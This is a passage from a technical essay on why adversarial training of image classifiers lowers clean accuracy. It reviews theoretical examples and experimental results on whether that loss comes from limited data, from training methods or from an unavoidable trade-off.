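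This argument doesn't involve a training set, so more data cannot help. For a slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a linear classifier adversarially trained on unlimited data has clean and robust accuracy of exactly 95%. It loses almost five points of clean accuracy because the features that would provide them are useless under attack. But at the smaller radius of 0.015, the weighted sum is more robust than the first feature alone and loses almost no clean accuracy. The unavoidable loss of clean accuracy therefore depends on how strong the attack is relative to the weak features.

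There is some evidence that this happens with real data. In linear classifiers for MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that standard training used even weakly correlated pixels, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the better-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding the others raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Elimadi (2026) similarly found in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that small adversarially trained models dropped exactly the features that an attacker could easily erase.

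### When the best clean and robust predictors coincide

Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when one predictor is best for both clean and attacked inputs. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* gives an example in which nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the target for each is the number itself plus some noise. The few other inputs lie slightly above or below a whole number and have the same target as that number, apart from noise. The true function is therefore a staircase, although a straight line is correct for nearly every input.

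With 40 training examples, standard training learns roughly the straight line. Adversarial training has to keep the function flat around each example, so it learns a few steps and does badly elsewhere. With 25,000 examples, the data cover every step, and adversarial training has lower clean error than standard training. The loss is convex, so a failure to find the best fit can't explain why adversarial training does worse with few examples.

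*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same effect in linear regression without noise. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), whose answer is 1. The minimum-norm fit has weights (0, 0, 1). If an attacker changes the input to (1, 1, 0), whose answer is still 1, the minimum-norm fit to both points has weights (0.5, 0.5, 1).

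The robust model has correctly learned that the first two weights add up to 1, but it sets each to 0.5 when the true values are 1 and 0. If the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the clean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75, mostly because of the error in the second weight. A few more varied examples would determine each weight separately and remove this increase.

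Unlabelled inputs can also remove it, if an ordinary model supplies pseudo-labels, as in Carmon and colleagues' work. In the linear version of this robust self-training, the robust model uses the weights that fit the labelled example under attack while keeping predictions on the unlabelled inputs as close as possible to the ordinary model's. Because the second coordinate varies more, this keeps its weight small. The resulting weights are about (0.91, 0.09, 1), with a squared error of 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression the method never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

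On CIFAR-10 it reduced the cost but did not eliminate it. All the networks below are Wide ResNet-28-10s, and the attack radius is 8/255.

| Training | Extra unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. The later networks trained on generated images did better still, with clean accuracies of up to 95.1%. This comparison is rough, because their architectures differed and standard training might also benefit from the same images, but it suggests that a large part of the original loss was avoidable.

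The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of attack. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks against rotations and small shifts instead of pixel changes, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy only because the training set is finite, the drop should shrink as the set grows. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* reports that it did on subsets of CIFAR-10, and extrapolates it to zero. Tsipras and colleagues found instead that adversarial training helped clean accuracy or did little harm with few examples, and that the drop appeared as they added more. The benefit was clearest on MNIST, where *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* attributes the later drop to a poor initialisation. With a better one, adversarial and standard training reached the same small error. This doesn't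 settle the disagreement about CIFAR-10, where neither group could train on more than 50,000 labelled images.

### How far apart are the classes?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on image datasets, because the classes are far apart relative to the attack radius. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual CIFAR-10 attack radius is 0.031, so balls of that radius around two images can overlap only if the images are less than 0.062 apart. The closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart. On SVHN the smallest distance is 0.094, after removing three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257.

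If all possible members of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate under any attack of radius r. This classifier gives each image the label of the class with the nearest member. An attack moves an image by at most r, so the image stays within r of its own class and at least r from every other class.

This rules out one explanation for the loss of accuracy, that CIFAR-10 contains many nearly identical images with different labels. But the theorem depends on the distance between whole classes, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge they can't establish from samples. Samples can be especially misleading when the inputs have many dimensions. In the example with 10,000 weak features, any two inputs differ considerably in at least one feature just by chance. Among 50,000 examples, the closest two with different labels would typically be more than 4 apart, about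 70 times the attack radius of 0.06. The classes would look widely separated, although no classifier for them can be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues reject that example as unrealistic because its classes overlap, but their test would not have detected the overlap. Photographs are more structured than independent Gaussian features, so the test may be more informative for them.

Even if a perfect classifier exists, training may not find it. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an adversarially trained network labelled 99.8% of the clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images. Standard training reached 93.8% on the test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the adversarially trained network's test accuracy to 85.2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current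 training methods, which generalise badly.

High training accuracy is weak evidence that the accuracy lost to adversarial training is avoidable, because a network that can memorise its training set will do well on it either way. With unlimited data the network could no longer memorise, and training and test accuracy would meet somewhere between 83.5% and 99.8%. If they met below the accuracy of standard training, adversarial training would still reduce accuracy.

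### An exact condition for Gaussian classes

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) works out when a drawback remains for one family of problems. Kumano trains simplified transformers on many small classification tasks. For each new task, a transformer receives some clean labelled examples as part of its input and has to classify attacked inputs without changing its weights. The class with label y is Gaussian with mean yμ and covariance Σ, and the attack is a perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is smaller than that of μ.

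With independent coordinates, the best linear classifiers give coordinate i a weight proportional to

clean: μᵢ / σᵢ²  attacked: μᵢ / (σᵢ² + τ)

where σᵢ² is the coordinate's variance and τ grows with the attack radius. If every useful coordinate has the same variance, adding τ shrinks all the weights by the same factor and changes no predictions. If the variances differ, it shifts weight away from the most precise coordinates. Kumano proves that, with unlimited tasks and examples, adversarial training loses clean accuracy exactly when the radius is above zero and the useful directions have at least two different variances.

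If two coordinates have means 2 and 0.5 and standard deviations 1 and 0.2, an attack of radius 1 makes τ about 0.79.

| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on clean inputs | 2 and 12.5 | 99.9% | 23% |
| Best under attack | 1.1 and 0.6 | 98.8% | 87% |

The second coordinate has very little noise, so the clean classifier relies on it, but an attack of radius 1 can easily overwhelm its mean of 0.5. In the earlier Gaussian example, all 3,072 coordinates had the same signal strength and noise, so the robust optimum gave up no clean accuracy. The only difficulty there was the shortage of examples.

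Real data will almost always have useful directions with different variances, so some loss of accuracy is normal when the classes are roughly Gaussian. But the loss can be far too small to notice. If both means in the example double and the attack stays the same, it is about one extra error in ten million predictions.

Kumano's simulations also show how an unavoidable loss of clean accuracy can develop as data accumulate. With 10 labelled examples per task, standard and adversarial training had about the same clean accuracy, 84.6% and 84.8%. With 100 examples the figures were 98.0% and 93.6%, and with 1,000 they were 98.4% and 94.0%. The gap in accuracy grew and then levelled off, much as in the experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, whereas in the staircase problem it shrank.

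### Attacks that leave the right answer unchanged

Part of the robust error can also be unavoidable, because some attacks change the right answer. To separate out this part, Vilucchio and colleagues also measure robust error under only consistent attacks, which leave the true score unchanged.

As in the noiseless regression described earlier, a consistent ℓ2 attack on a linear classifier exploits only the part of the learned weights perpendicular to the true weights. If their correlation is 0.8, that part is 0.6 times as long as the full learned weight vector, and a consistent attack of radius ε does as much damage as an ordinary attack of radius 0.6ε.

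The table shows the results of their formulas for Gaussian inputs with noiseless labels. The attack radius is a fifth of the inputs' standard deviation, which is the same in every direction.

| Correlation with the true weights | Clean error | Robust error, consistent attacks | Robust error, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.5% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 15.9% |

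More data improves the correlation, but Vilucchio and colleagues show that in their setting it never reaches 1 with a finite number of examples per dimension. Some consistent attacks therefore always succeed, and this part of the error comes from the limited sample. The remaining 15.9% comes from inputs so close to the true boundary that an attack can push them across it, and no amount of data would remove it.

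The two measures are bounds on the error we want to know. The consistent measure leaves out attacks that change the true score without changing the right label. Nobody knows the true score for photographs, so researchers must rely on human judgement, as did the study that attributed the predicted plateau near 90% to misread images.

### What measured bias contains

The clean error of an adversarially trained network is the sum of

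- the clean error of the best possible robust classifier,
- any extra error due to the network's limits or the training method, and
- any extra error due to the limited sample.

The bias that Yu and colleagues measured can include all of these. In the problem with one reliable feature, networks trained on unlimited data would all rely on that feature and make the same mistakes on 5% of clean inputs. This error is all bias and unavoidable. In the regression with three weights, if every training set contains only the same one example, every robust model learns (0.5, 0.5, 1). The squared error of 2.75 is then also all bias, but more varied examples would remove it. Measured bias is high in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

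The network may also be too small to represent a robust rule, as in Li and Li's theorem, or the training method may reduce accuracy without adding much robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues used smaller perturbations for CIFAR-10 training images that were already close to the decision boundary. Clean accuracy improved, while robustness hardly changed.

The sources of bias would be easiest to separate on data with a known robust optimum. One could adversarially train ordinary deep networks on the Gaussian tasks or on the problem with one reliable feature, measure their bias at several training-set sizes, and compare it with the bias of the exact robust optimum. Bias that falls as the training set grows comes from the limited sample. Any bias that remains above the optimum's comes from the network or the training method, and repeating the runs with wider networks would help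 to tell those two apart.

For photographs, a diffusion model could generate practically unlimited training and test images. Standard and adversarial training would need to use the same networks and the same images, with training sets ranging from 50,000 images to many millions. If the gap in clean accuracy between the two methods shrank towards zero, the loss of clean accuracy on real CIFAR-10 would probably be mostly due to sample size. If the gap levelled off, and wider networks and better training methods did not reduce it further, most of what remained would probably be unavoidable. Repeating the comparison at several perturbation radii would provide a further check, because an unavoidable gap should disappear as the radius approaches zero.
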